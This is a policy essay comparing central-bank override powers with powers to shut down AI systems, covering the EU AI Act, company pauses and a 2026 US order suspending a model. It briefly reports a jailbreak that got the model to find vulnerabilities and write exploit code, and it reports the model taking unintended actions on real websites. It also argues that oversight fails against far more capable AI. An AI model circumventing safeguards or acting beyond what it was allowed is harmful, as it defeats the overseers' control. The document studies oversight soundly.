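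In an ordinary year under C = 0.72, the government would gain about 0.30 by overriding, so it holds back. If it found a way round the override procedure that cost it only 0.1, such as a quiet change in the law, the formal cost would still be 0.72 but would no longer matter. With expected inflation unchanged, the bank would raise inflation in an ordinary year from 0.26% to 0.43%. Once the public caught on, expected inflation would double to about 0.6%. A bank's protection depends on the least costly way the government has of getting what it wants, so an elaborate override clause does not help much if dismissing the governor takes one signature.

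Giordani and Spagnolo reply in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence* that political institutions can protect the arrangement by slowing a government that wants to rewrite it, reducing what it would gain, or stopping it altogether. Even delay helps, because many people will have signed new contracts by the time a new law passes. McCallum's point is hard to answer where one person can change the rules by decree, as Turkey's president did in 2018. It is much weaker in the euro area, where every member state would have to agree to a new treaty.

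McCallum also questioned whether delegation needs so much protection. A central bank can see that trying to surprise people every year produces only inflation, and it may decline to try. If so, the bias these arrangements are meant to correct is smaller than the standard model implies, and the override matters mainly for slumps.

Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, examined how far delegation helps when reversing it is costly. If the government can replace the banker freely, delegation does nothing for credibility. Making replacement costly gives a better result than the government would get if nobody believed its promises. In the one-period model, a higher cost reduces excess inflation but eliminates it only if the cost is infinite. Jensen's cost rises with the square of the change, so small reversals cost very little and the government always makes one. Lohmann's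 fixed cost applies in full to even a tiny correction, so there is a range in which the government leaves her bank completely alone. A published order that embarrasses ministers whatever its size is more like Lohmann's case, while a series of small private concessions is more like Jensen's.

Jensen also finds that the cost of replacing a central banker makes the best policy harder to sustain. A government that deals with the public year after year keeps its word partly because it fears the bad result of breaking it, and a replacement cost makes that result milder. Driffill and Rotondi dispute this pessimistic conclusion in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*. They find that when sacking and replacing a central banker is costly, delegation lets more economies sustain zero inflation than could do so without it.

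The disagreement is about what makes a government keep its promises. Making reversal legally harder helps if the main constraint is the law, but if it is fear of losing the public's trust, the legal barrier may reduce that fear. Most governments probably need both constraints, and for them the models don't clearly show whether making reversal harder always improves policy.

Mihov and Sibert would rather do without the government's threat. They model a two-member committee whose members serve overlapping two-period terms. Hawks always vote for zero inflation, doves want some, and the public doesn't know who is which. A newly appointed dove has a reason to vote like a hawk: if people think the dove might be a hawk, they will expect less inflation next period, and it will then take less inflation to surprise them. But the immediate benefit of voting for inflation rises with the square of the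 shock, so the dove keeps voting like a hawk when the shock is small and votes for inflation when it is large.

In Mihov and Sibert's model, the committee ignores small shocks and responds to large ones, much like the central bank in Lohmann's model, so the government has no excuse to intervene. Over a wide range of conditions, the committee does better than either a strict zero-inflation rule or a single dove. But this result depends on some members voting for zero inflation whatever happens, and on an assumed compromise between hawks and doves that Mihov and Sibert admit is ad hoc. The government still chooses the members, and governments have used appointments to regain influence they had given up by law.

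### A boss who can only promise

The deterrent to using an override does not have to be written in a statute. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) assumes that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. No contract can really give the decision away, so formal authority stays at the top. But bosses can promise not to interfere, and keep the promise because they would lose more than they gained by breaking it.

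Economists call this a relational contract, an understanding that no court enforces and that lasts only while both sides gain from it. A boss keeps to it if the one-time gain from overruling is smaller than the later benefits the boss would lose.

Suppose the government faces no legal or political penalty for overriding the central bank, but the public would never again believe in the bank's independence. The government's average loss would rise from 2.15 to 2.80 a year, an extra 0.65 in every later year. If it gives each year 80% of the weight of the one before, those extra losses are equivalent to losing 2.6 today. Overriding the bank would gain the government 0.28 in an ordinary year and 4.96 in a slump, so it would override only in the slump. A bank that understood this would give way in the slump before being overridden. This is Lohmann's result without any statutory penalty.

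A more patient government, which gave each year 90% of the weight of the one before, would value the later losses at about 5.8 and would not overrule the bank even in the slump. A minister who expects to be out of office within a year gives the future very little weight, so the promise is weak even in quiet times. A statute helps in this case because the market reaction and the row in Parliament come at once, while the minister is still in office.

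The promise also depends on what the boss knows. A boss who never learns what the subordinate has decided, or why, isn't tempted to interfere. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) starts from this idea, and defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A boss can have the first without the second because finding things out takes effort.

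In this model, the boss has all the formal authority, and she and her subordinate each investigate possible projects. If the boss learns enough, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate does, she approves whatever he proposes, since choosing blindly would be worse. Suppose the boss has a 20% chance of being well informed and the subordinate has a 50% chance. The boss then decides in 20% of cases and the subordinate in 40% (0.8 × 0.5). In the remaining 40%, neither knows enough and no project goes ahead.

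A boss who investigates more gains control, but her subordinate puts in less effort because he has less reason to research a decision he won't get to make. If their interests are far apart, he may also withhold information so that she can't use it to overrule him. He has an advantage when a decision is urgent, because she has less time to check. A finance ministry facing a central bank with its own forecasters and market traders is in much the same position. It may have an override power but not know enough to tell whether the bank is stubborn or well informed. Overrides would then be rare even if C were small, without the bank having to give way.

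In what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, a boss lets a subordinate go ahead with a project without permission. She can stop it later, but only at a large loss, so she does so only when a great deal is at stake. This is close to Lohmann's arrangement, except that in Aghion and Tirole's example the boss does overrule the subordinate, because he must choose between separate projects and can't partly accommodate her, whereas a central bank can always move by another tenth of a point.

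They suggest measuring real authority by counting how often a boss overrules people, but only after correcting for proposals that subordinates never make because they know the boss would reject them. In the central bank example, the uncorrected count is useless because it is zero whether C is 0 and the government controls everything, C is unlimited and the bank does, or C is 0.72 and the bank decides in ordinary years but makes large concessions in a slump. The difference shows only in the bank's response to a slump, with inflation of 3.00%, 1.05% and 2.05% respectively.

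## Which explanation of the rarity of overrides fits the record?

No single explanation fits every case. Most of the time, governments and central banks seem to have agreed closely enough that ministers had little to override. When they did disagree, ministers mostly chose not to issue a direction because it would have done them too much harm, and they often got part of what they wanted in other ways. The evidence that banks give way in advance to the threat of an override is weak, but this behaviour would also be the hardest for outsiders to detect.

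### Five explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | Why the government doesn't override | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodation | The bank gives way first | Policy moves towards the government's wishes before any open fight, especially where an override would be easy |
| High cost | An override would hurt the government more than the bank's policy does | Serious disagreements in which ministers consider the power and reject it |
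| Cheaper means | Pressure, appointments or a new target achieve enough | Disputes that end with a new governor, a new target or a private bargain |
| Agreement | The government set the goal and chose the officials, so both sides want much the same | Few serious disputes, mostly after a change of government |
| No emergency | The extreme circumstances that the law requires have not arisen | Overrides in real emergencies, and in countries whose law has no emergency test |

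The "no emergency" explanation is the easiest to reject as a general account. It can apply only in Britain, because Canadian and Australian ministers need only a disagreement with the bank to use their powers, and they have never used them either. It also fits the British record poorly. In *2014 Parliamentary Question to the HM Treasury*, a government minister confirmed in reply to Barnett (2014) that the Treasury had not used section 19 even in the worst financial crisis in generations. The Bank may already have been doing what the Treasury wanted, but then agreement, not the lack of an emergency, explains why the Treasury did not use the power in 2008.

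The other four explanations overlap. In Lohmann's model, for example, the loss a government would suffer by overriding the bank determines how much the bank has to accommodate it, and a large loss also gives ministers a reason to look for a less damaging alternative.

### What a count of zero can't show

Britain has had no overrides, either before 1997, when the Chancellor set interest rates, or since the Bank of England took over that decision.

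The record is also short. The Canadian power dates from 1967, the Australian one from 1960 and the British one from 1998, for a combined total of about 154 years. If each country overrode its bank once every fifty years on average, at random, there would be roughly a 4% chance of seeing no overrides in that time, so overrides are probably rarer than that. But if Britain's true rate were one every twenty years, there would still be a 23% chance of having seen none there by now.

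Political scientists met the same problem in the United States. Many thought that regulatory agencies had escaped congressional control, because Congress seldom held hearings on them and barely looked at their budgets and appointments. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, a 1982 magazine article, pointed out that a Congress in full control would behave the same way. Hearings take time, so members would save them for agencies that strayed from what Congress wanted. The more an agency feared this "club behind the door", the less often Congress would need to use it. *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983) develops the argument.

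By Weingast and Moran's logic, an agency isn't necessarily independent just because Congress rarely uses its powers over it, but this doesn't show that Congress is in control, since powers that don't work would also go unused. A commentary from AIER, an American free-market think tank, therefore goes too far when it compares Congress's powers to nuclear weapons and treats the fact that nobody needs to use them as evidence of their strength.

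They therefore looked instead at whether an agency's decisions changed when its overseers did. They studied the FTC, which people in the late 1970s considered the classic runaway agency. They measured the views of the senators on its oversight subcommittee with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group. These ratings alone correctly predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1964 and 1976, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under a new consumer credit law, and a smaller share under an older law protecting small shops, when the subcommittee was more liberal.

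After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it before. Its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. Weingast and Moran read Congress's punishment of the FTC in 1979 as a new committee reversing the old one's policy. In their view, the FTC had been doing what its overseers wanted all along.

The magazine *Regulation*, which had published the article, printed two replies on its letters page under the title *Politics and Economic Inefficiency*. Paul Chassy, a law professor, thought the changes in the FTC's cases had simpler causes. He said cases under the small-shops law fell because a particular chairman left, and consumer cases fell because the FTC had begun to write general rules instead of suing firms one at a time. Robert Katzmann of the Brookings Institution objected that Weingast and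 Moran had ignored the House of Representatives. He added that the subcommittee had changed just as business lobbying became more skilful and the public lost faith in regulation, so the ratings could reflect a wider shift in opinion. Weingast and Moran answered that the mix of cases had followed even small yearly changes in the subcommittee, which the FTC's internal workings could not explain.

Even the premise was open to doubt. In *Federal Trade Commission policy making and Congress, 1970-1983*, Mitchell (1984) found that Congress had overseen the FTC thoroughly. In *The congressional-bureaucratic system*, Weingast (1984) conceded that he had argued "an extreme view" and was not trying to show whether Congress dominated the agencies or only shared influence over them.

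Katzmann's most useful point for central banks was that Congress left the FTC alone because it was content with the FTC's work, and Weingast and Moran agreed. But Congress may be content with an agency because the agency fears punishment, or because the agency's leaders share its views. The FTC's chairman from 1977 had been chief of staff of the Senate committee to which the subcommittee belonged. So their test can detect congressional influence, but it can't show whether the agency was accommodating Congress, already agreed with it, or was led by well-chosen appointees.

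### The cases

Canada in 1961, Japan, the United States and Turkey had no real override of interest rates, so these cases aren't direct evidence of why such a power goes unused, but they show how central banks and governments behave when they disagree.

| Case | Fits | Counts against | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1946–97 | Cheaper means | No emergency | The Treasury got its way without directions, under a law with no emergency test |
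| Canada, 1961 | – | Agreement | The government and the governor fought in public |
| United States, 1971–72 | Accommodation | – | The Fed probably eased sooner and further because of Nixon's pressure |
| Canada, early 1990s | Cheaper means | No emergency | A disagreement was enough for a directive, but a change of governor ended this one |
| Japan, 2000 | – | Accommodation, agreement | The board refused a public request to wait |
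| Britain, 2008: interest rates | Agreement | No emergency | Circumstances were extreme, but the Bank was already cutting |
| Britain, 2008: lending to banks | High cost, cheaper means | Agreement | The Chancellor wanted more lending, avoided a direction and got much of it anyway |
| India, 2018 | Cheaper means | Agreement | Most of the concessions came under a new governor |
| New Zealand, 2019 and 2023 | Cheaper means | No emergency | A new mandate was permanent, while an order would have needed renewing |
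| Britain, 2020 | Agreement or accommodation | No emergency | The same bond purchases served the Bank's target and the Treasury's borrowing |
| Turkey, 2019–21 | Cheaper means | High cost | The president kept to his course after the lira fell by 13% |
| Australia, 2024 | High cost or agreement | No emergency | The Treasurer refused to use a power that required only a disagreement |
| United States, 2025–26 | – | Accommodation, agreement | The Fed's rate stayed more than two points above what Trump wanted |

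Japan's refusal is the clearest case against accommodation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The government could only ask for a delay, so the board had no override to fear, and under Lohmann's model such a bank would follow its own preferences. The best case for accommodation, Burns in 1971, also comes from a country without an override, so he wasn't responding to the prospect of a formal direction.

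Only one piece of testimony comes from inside a bank that the government could override. The Citizens Party, a small Australian party that campaigned to keep section 11, quotes the former governor Ian Macfarlane as saying that in his time the power "was definitely on people's minds". Accommodation requires this, but officials can think about a power without changing interest rates because of it. The current governor, Michele Bullock, called herself "agnostic" about repeal, and one might expect her to want the power gone if the threat had shaped her decisions. But Pascoe (2024), in *Conspiracy or stuff up, the RBA review is a crock*, took her remark as a sign of how little she dared to say.

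There is better evidence that ministers avoid overrides because of the damage they would cause, since one minister wrote down that reasoning. In Hansard's *Financial Services Bill Debate* (2012), the Treasury minister Lord Sassoon quoted from Alistair Darling's account of the financial crisis. Officials had told Darling that directing the Bank might be legally possible, and he concluded that a public row with the governor would be "disastrous". Sassoon called the 1946 power a "nuclear option" and thought using it could cause a crisis of leadership at the Bank and do more damage than the problem it was meant to fix. This dispute was over lending to banks, but a row over interest rates would hardly have been less damaging.

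Parliament was then creating a narrower power, for crises in which public money is at risk, and Sassoon described it as "targeted and usable". If ministers avoid using the old power because of the damage it would do them, they should be more willing to use the new one. In the same debate, Baroness Noakes said that general powers of direction work mainly through the threat of using them. She and Sassoon could both be right, but a threat is not very believable when carrying it out would do so much damage to the person making it.

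Turkey shows that punishment by markets doesn't always deter a government. One reason is that savers bore much of the loss, while Erdoğan won the next election. Given his theory of inflation, he may also have expected the punishment to be brief. The market's mild response to his first two dismissals also gave him less reason to fear its response to the third.

Governments' easier means of influencing a central bank often fail, which counts against the explanation that these means make overrides unnecessary. Trump tried private demands, public abuse and new appointments, and still did not get the interest rate he wanted. Such means seem to work best when the government and the bank disagree only modestly. When Lord Peston asked in the 2012 debate whether a Chancellor could still tell the Governor privately that he was "a bit worried", Sassoon said that such confidential meetings were important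 and that the principals now met much more regularly than in the past.

Agreement between governments and central banks explains the years without open conflict, which are most of them. In Australia, that agreement had a formal basis. Parliament of Australia's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report* describes a 1996 joint statement with the bank in which the government promised to respect the bank's independence. But a published promise also makes an override more embarrassing, so the lack of conflict that followed fits almost as well with the explanation that governments avoid overrides because of the political damage.

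### Overriding a bank and dismissing its officials

Issuing a direction usually forces ministers to take public responsibility for their decision, whereas dismissing a central banker lets them talk about something else, such as Coyne's pension, Sanusi's "financial recklessness", Cook's mortgages or the cost of Powell's buildings. The government then does not have to say what interest rate it wants or defend the results.

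Dismissal can also achieve more than an override. A British order lapses after three months at most, while whoever takes Cook's seat could vote on interest rates until 2038. A dismissal may also make the remaining officials less willing to resist the government. But an accusation of misconduct is a factual claim, and a court can examine whether it is true and whether it is the real reason for the dismissal. Judges have much less to examine in a direction, which doesn't depend on any claim about someone's conduct.

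The simplest explanation is that governments use whatever route the law leaves open and give the reasons it requires. Accusations about conduct appear mainly where the law protects the official, as in the disputes over Coyne, Sanusi and Cook. The cases only partly support the view that recent governments chose dismissal because it hides their responsibility. Neither Trump nor Erdoğan had an override to choose. Erdoğan also hid very little, since he said publicly that Çetinkaya had ignored his demands, and Bangladesh's finance minister spoke of the new government's priorities.

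Canada, Australia, Britain and New Zealand all have override powers, and none has dismissed a governor since acquiring them. Pascoe thinks the Coyne affair shows that it is wise to have such a procedure for when a bank and a government are deadlocked. He may be right, but these four countries also have stable governments and strong courts, so the override may explain little of the absence of dismissals. A test would need a government that had both override and dismissal powers and wanted to use one of them.

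Parliament of Australia reports that the 2023 review of the Australian bank supported repealing section 11 partly because inflation had been higher in countries where governments had intervened in monetary policy. Governments have issued hardly any formal overrides, so that evidence presumably comes from pressure and dismissals. We can learn little from it about what a published order would do.

### Checks and balances

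Whether a government can override a central bank or dismiss its officials depends partly on how many people or institutions have to agree. Political scientists call these veto players, and examples include coalition partners and second chambers of parliament. Keefer and Stasavage (2002), in *Checks and balances, private information, and the credibility of monetary commitments*, argue that central bank independence makes promises of low inflation believable only where there are several veto players.

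Suppose the bank wants 1% inflation, the government wants 2.5%, and an override costs nothing. If the government can act alone, the bank has to set 2.5%. If an override also needs the consent of a coalition partner that wants 1.5%, the bank can set 1.5%, because the partner would reject any change from there. If the partner wanted 1%, the bank could set 1%. The bank has more freedom when the people who must agree to an override disagree more with each other.

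Without an independent central bank, having several veto players might only make policy hard to change, even if the policy is bad. With one, the veto players would have to agree before changing the bank's policy. Keefer and Stasavage's 2003 paper *The limits of delegation* found that where there were several veto players, delegation improved credibility more and governments replaced central bank governors for political reasons less often. Both effects were stronger where the veto players were further apart politically.

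The need for other people's consent explains the history of dismissals well. Erdoğan needed only his own signature to dismiss governors, while Canada's Senate blocked the bill to remove Coyne, and an American judge and a single senator obstructed the case against Powell. It explains much less about why overrides go unused. A Canadian or Australian cabinet can issue an order without a vote in Parliament, so a lack of consent can't have stopped majority governments there. Publicity, markets and voters must have deterred them.

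Extra veto players do not always protect the bank either. In 2024 the Australian Greens used their votes in the Senate to demand an override that the Treasurer did not want. The Canberra Times' *RBA rate calls still face potential parliament veto* reported that Gordon de Brouwer, who had sat on the review panel, preferred to leave intervention to legislation, which he thought would shield the bank from the politics of the day. Requiring legislation would also have allowed the Senate to block a justified override in a crisis.

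*Limits of delegation* aside, the trade-off between keeping promises and adapting may be milder than it looks. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* (2010), from the Inter-American Development Bank, disputes that countries with more veto players must be worse at changing course. Parties that expect to deal with each other for years can agree to act in an emergency and return to the old policy afterwards, so some countries may be better than others at both keeping promises and adapting.

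### What evidence would decide it

The most direct test would compare what the government privately wanted with what the bank did. One could take an equation for the bank's usual behaviour, like the one Siklos estimated for Coyne's Bank of Canada, and add one term, θg. Here g is the gap between the interest rate the government wanted and the rate the bank would otherwise have set, and θ measures how far the bank moved to close it. If the two sides mostly agree, g is small. If the government disagrees strongly but the consequences of an override deter it, g is large and θ is close to zero. If the bank accommodates the government in the way Lohmann describes, θ is near zero while the gap is small and rises once the gap is large enough to make an override worthwhile. If the government gets its way through easier means, such as appointments or new targets, policy should shift only after those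 changes.

Measuring g is difficult because ministers rarely record the interest rate they want, and their public statements may be for show. Archives will help. British government papers normally become public after about twenty years, so those from the 2008 crisis should start to appear around 2029. Central bank records matter as much, because only they could show officials discussing how far the bank could go before the government stepped in.

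A change in the law would offer another test. If Canada adopted the proposal by Kronick and colleagues to put every directive to Parliament as a motion, overriding the Bank of Canada would become harder while the inflation target stayed the same. A Bank that had been accommodating ministers could then follow its own view more closely, while one that had simply agreed with them would not change its decisions. Australia came close to such a change before its government decided to keep section 11.

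Researchers could also repeat Weingast and Moran's test at elections, by checking whether a bank's decisions shift when a government with different views takes office but keeps the same target. In Britain in 2024, for example, Labour replaced the Conservatives and Reeves confirmed the 2% target. A single election would prove little, because a new government also changes taxes and spending, which the bank has to respond to whatever it thinks of the government.

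## What powers to shut down AI systems exist, and have they been used?

Users, companies and governments can all stop AI systems, and all three have done so. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut foreigners off from its two most powerful models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone for nearly three weeks. The government apparently relied on export law, because Congress has never passed a law on government orders to shut down AI models.

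An AI model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that a company sets by training the model on data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Shutdown authority means both the recognised right to stop a system and the practical ability to do it, which depends on who holds the weights and the computers.

| Who | What they can stop | How | What is out of reach |
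|---|---|---|---|
| User or operator | One action, one session or their own deployment | Refusing permission, interrupting, withdrawing passwords, switching off their own machines | Other people's copies and actions already completed |
| Company that runs the model | A customer's access, a release, a training run or a whole model on its own servers | Control of the weights and the computers | Copies of weights that it has published or lost |
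| State | Potentially anything a company can stop | Orders, fines and court injunctions, where the law allows them | Copies abroad or in unknown hands |

### The user's stop button

Someone who uses an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) can usually interrupt it or refuse it permission for a particular step. This prevents further actions but does not recall a payment or email the agent has already sent.

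Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar. The system must stop "in a safe state", because cutting a machine's power mid-task can be more dangerous than letting it finish. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

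Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Even then, the stop button will be compulsory only for uses on the EU's high-risk lists, which usually won't cover a general-purpose coding agent, however capable it is.

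### Stops that companies impose on themselves

A company that keeps its model's weights private can do much more than a user. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The main drawback is probably that tests on imitation websites are a poorer guide to what an agent will do on real ones.

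On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had taken a larger step by delaying pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the delay.

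Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) until its filters against misuse improve, which has delayed some launches, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. More than 100 staff are moving to safety and security work, including several senior people who had led efforts to make models more capable. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models.

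Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a much smaller effect, based on a forecasting model from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. In that model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The two estimates measure different things, since Anthropic could lose much of its lead over its rivals without much changing when somebody builds a dangerous system, especially as its own research continues in the meantime.

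In Lifland's model, the 14-day wait delays automation more than the training delay does, though it looks like the smaller sacrifice, because it recurs with every new AI model and the training delay happens only once. If Anthropic kept to the wait throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

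All of these were Anthropic's own decisions, and Anthropic can reverse them. It has promised to extend the training delay if it is not satisfied by January, but nobody outside the company has to approve that judgment. In September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to leaving such choices to the industry, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public, which it did in November. The delay is some evidence that a company in that position will sometimes hold itself back, but we cannot infer from a six-week delay what it would do if the right delay were a year.

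Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks one company could usefully pause on its own. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that it stop all frontier training, and perhaps smaller-scale capabilities research too, and move the staff to alignment and products. It would resume if its rivals didn't follow. He argues that one company can define a pause around its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. Companies could instead promise to pause if others do, but they would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which he thinks they tend not to do.

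The US government has so far mostly encouraged companies to restrain themselves. Roll Call reported that an executive order in June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. In late September, Donald Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

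### What governments can order

The EU has the clearest legal powers. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a national regulator that finds a dangerous system in breach of the Act can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. The European Commission oversees general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and Article 93 lets it request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall one. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026. A withdrawal would apply to the EU market, so the model could keep running elsewhere.

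European regulators have also stopped AI services under older laws. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it changed its privacy practices. In 2024 Britain's data protection authority made a leisure company stop using facial recognition to check its employees' attendance.

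Britain has no law specifically for shutting down a frontier AI model. In a serious enough emergency, ministers could perhaps use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them ban specified activities by regulation. Such regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after thirty days in any case. These limits are stricter than those on the Treasury's reserve power over interest rates. Nobody has tested whether the regulations could cover an AI model.

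CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that frontier AI measures in California, New York, Illinois and other American states mainly require companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks. When the lawmakers behind the three strongest state laws grew alarmed in September 2026, they publicly urged the companies to work together on slowing down (Senator Gounardes's office, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*).

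In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger measure, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from starting to train a very large model unless they could carry out a "full shutdown", meaning they could stop the training run and every copy of the model under their control. Developers would also have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of their uses.

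### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

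*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. The formal order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order as covering every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

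The order cut off Americans too, although its wording did not require this. But the R Street Institute noted that nothing in the order prevented an American from querying the model and forwarding the answers abroad. Anthropic's other models stayed online, and the order did not require the company to delete any weights.

The legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department can send a company a private letter requiring a licence for a particular export, with immediate effect. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Rozenshtein calls this the first use of export controls on access to an AI model, and thinks the authority plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia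 and China, yet applied to all foreigners. Someone who queries an online model also never receives the weights, so it is hard to see what Anthropic has exported.

The department's best answer is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The Harvard essay counters by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules still don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, and the department lifted it a week later.

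Anthropic and Sacks differed on how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tested eight other models, including older and weaker ones, and that all of them could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders could check it. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, so the government had a reasonable case for asking for a repair. On the public evidence, it had a much weaker case for ordering the whole model shut down.

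Customers lost access to both models, and the new filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic got the order lifted by agreeing, in addition to the repair, to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. It also promised officials earlier access to new models and a large share of computing power for testing. The government had a reason to settle too, because a long ban could, in Rozenshtein's view, shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

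### Proposals for new powers

Two days before the order, Anthropic had asked Congress to give the government a power of this kind, which would let it block or delay a release that posed catastrophic risks. Quartz (2026) reports that the plan would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, made by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) contrasts this with a plan OpenAI had published eight days earlier, under which the evaluator could not block a release.

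The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, falls between the two. It provides for licensed private verifiers to assess the largest developers' safety practices (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). If a verifier concludes that a product is too dangerous to release, the US attorney general or a state's attorney general could ask a court to stop the release, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the power to halt a release but objected that the company would still make the first decision, despite its strong incentive to go ahead.

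No government is publicly known to have stopped a frontier training run. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would let the government block a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", a phrase that fairly describes how his company experienced the June order. He still opposes a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable".

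Lifland supports the blocking power but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements, because the science of measuring these risks is too immature. That is a reason to prefer another of Amodei's proposals, which would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Officials would still have to decide which models count as much stronger, but not whether each one is safe. In Lifland's model, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

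Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this proposal with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Liability would give a company a financial reason to stop a dangerous model before anyone ordered it to.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. As Reason described it in November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, and pause advanced development. Stopping would be the default, so officials would not have to justify each stop separately, but they would have to decide which systems had the forbidden traits.

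On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would pursue a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and independent checks when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The proposal is a statement of principle, and Britain would still need a law setting out who could order a company to stop a model, and on what grounds.

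## What does the central bank record imply for keeping a power to shut AI down?

A legal power to shut down an AI system is of little use if shutting it down would do more damage than leaving it on. The central bank record suggests this danger, because Britain, Canada and Australia have had override powers for decades and never used them. But the main reason for making a central bank hard to override does not apply to AI. Low inflation depends on people believing the bank's promise to keep it low, and most AI services involve no promise of that kind. People who delegate work to AI should therefore mostly try to keep shutdown easy and limit the damage it does, even though central bank laws often make an override difficult on purpose.

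*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) compares oversight of central banks with oversight of AI. A central bank publishes its reasons, its leaders answer legislators' questions, and the government can replace those leaders. These checks work separately, so a bank that explains itself badly still has to testify. But all three require overseers who can judge the bank for themselves. Legislators can, because they have economists on their staff and anyone can look up the inflation rate. Rost argues that all three checks would fail together for an AI far more capable than its overseers, because they could not follow its explanations, test its answers or tell when to replace it.

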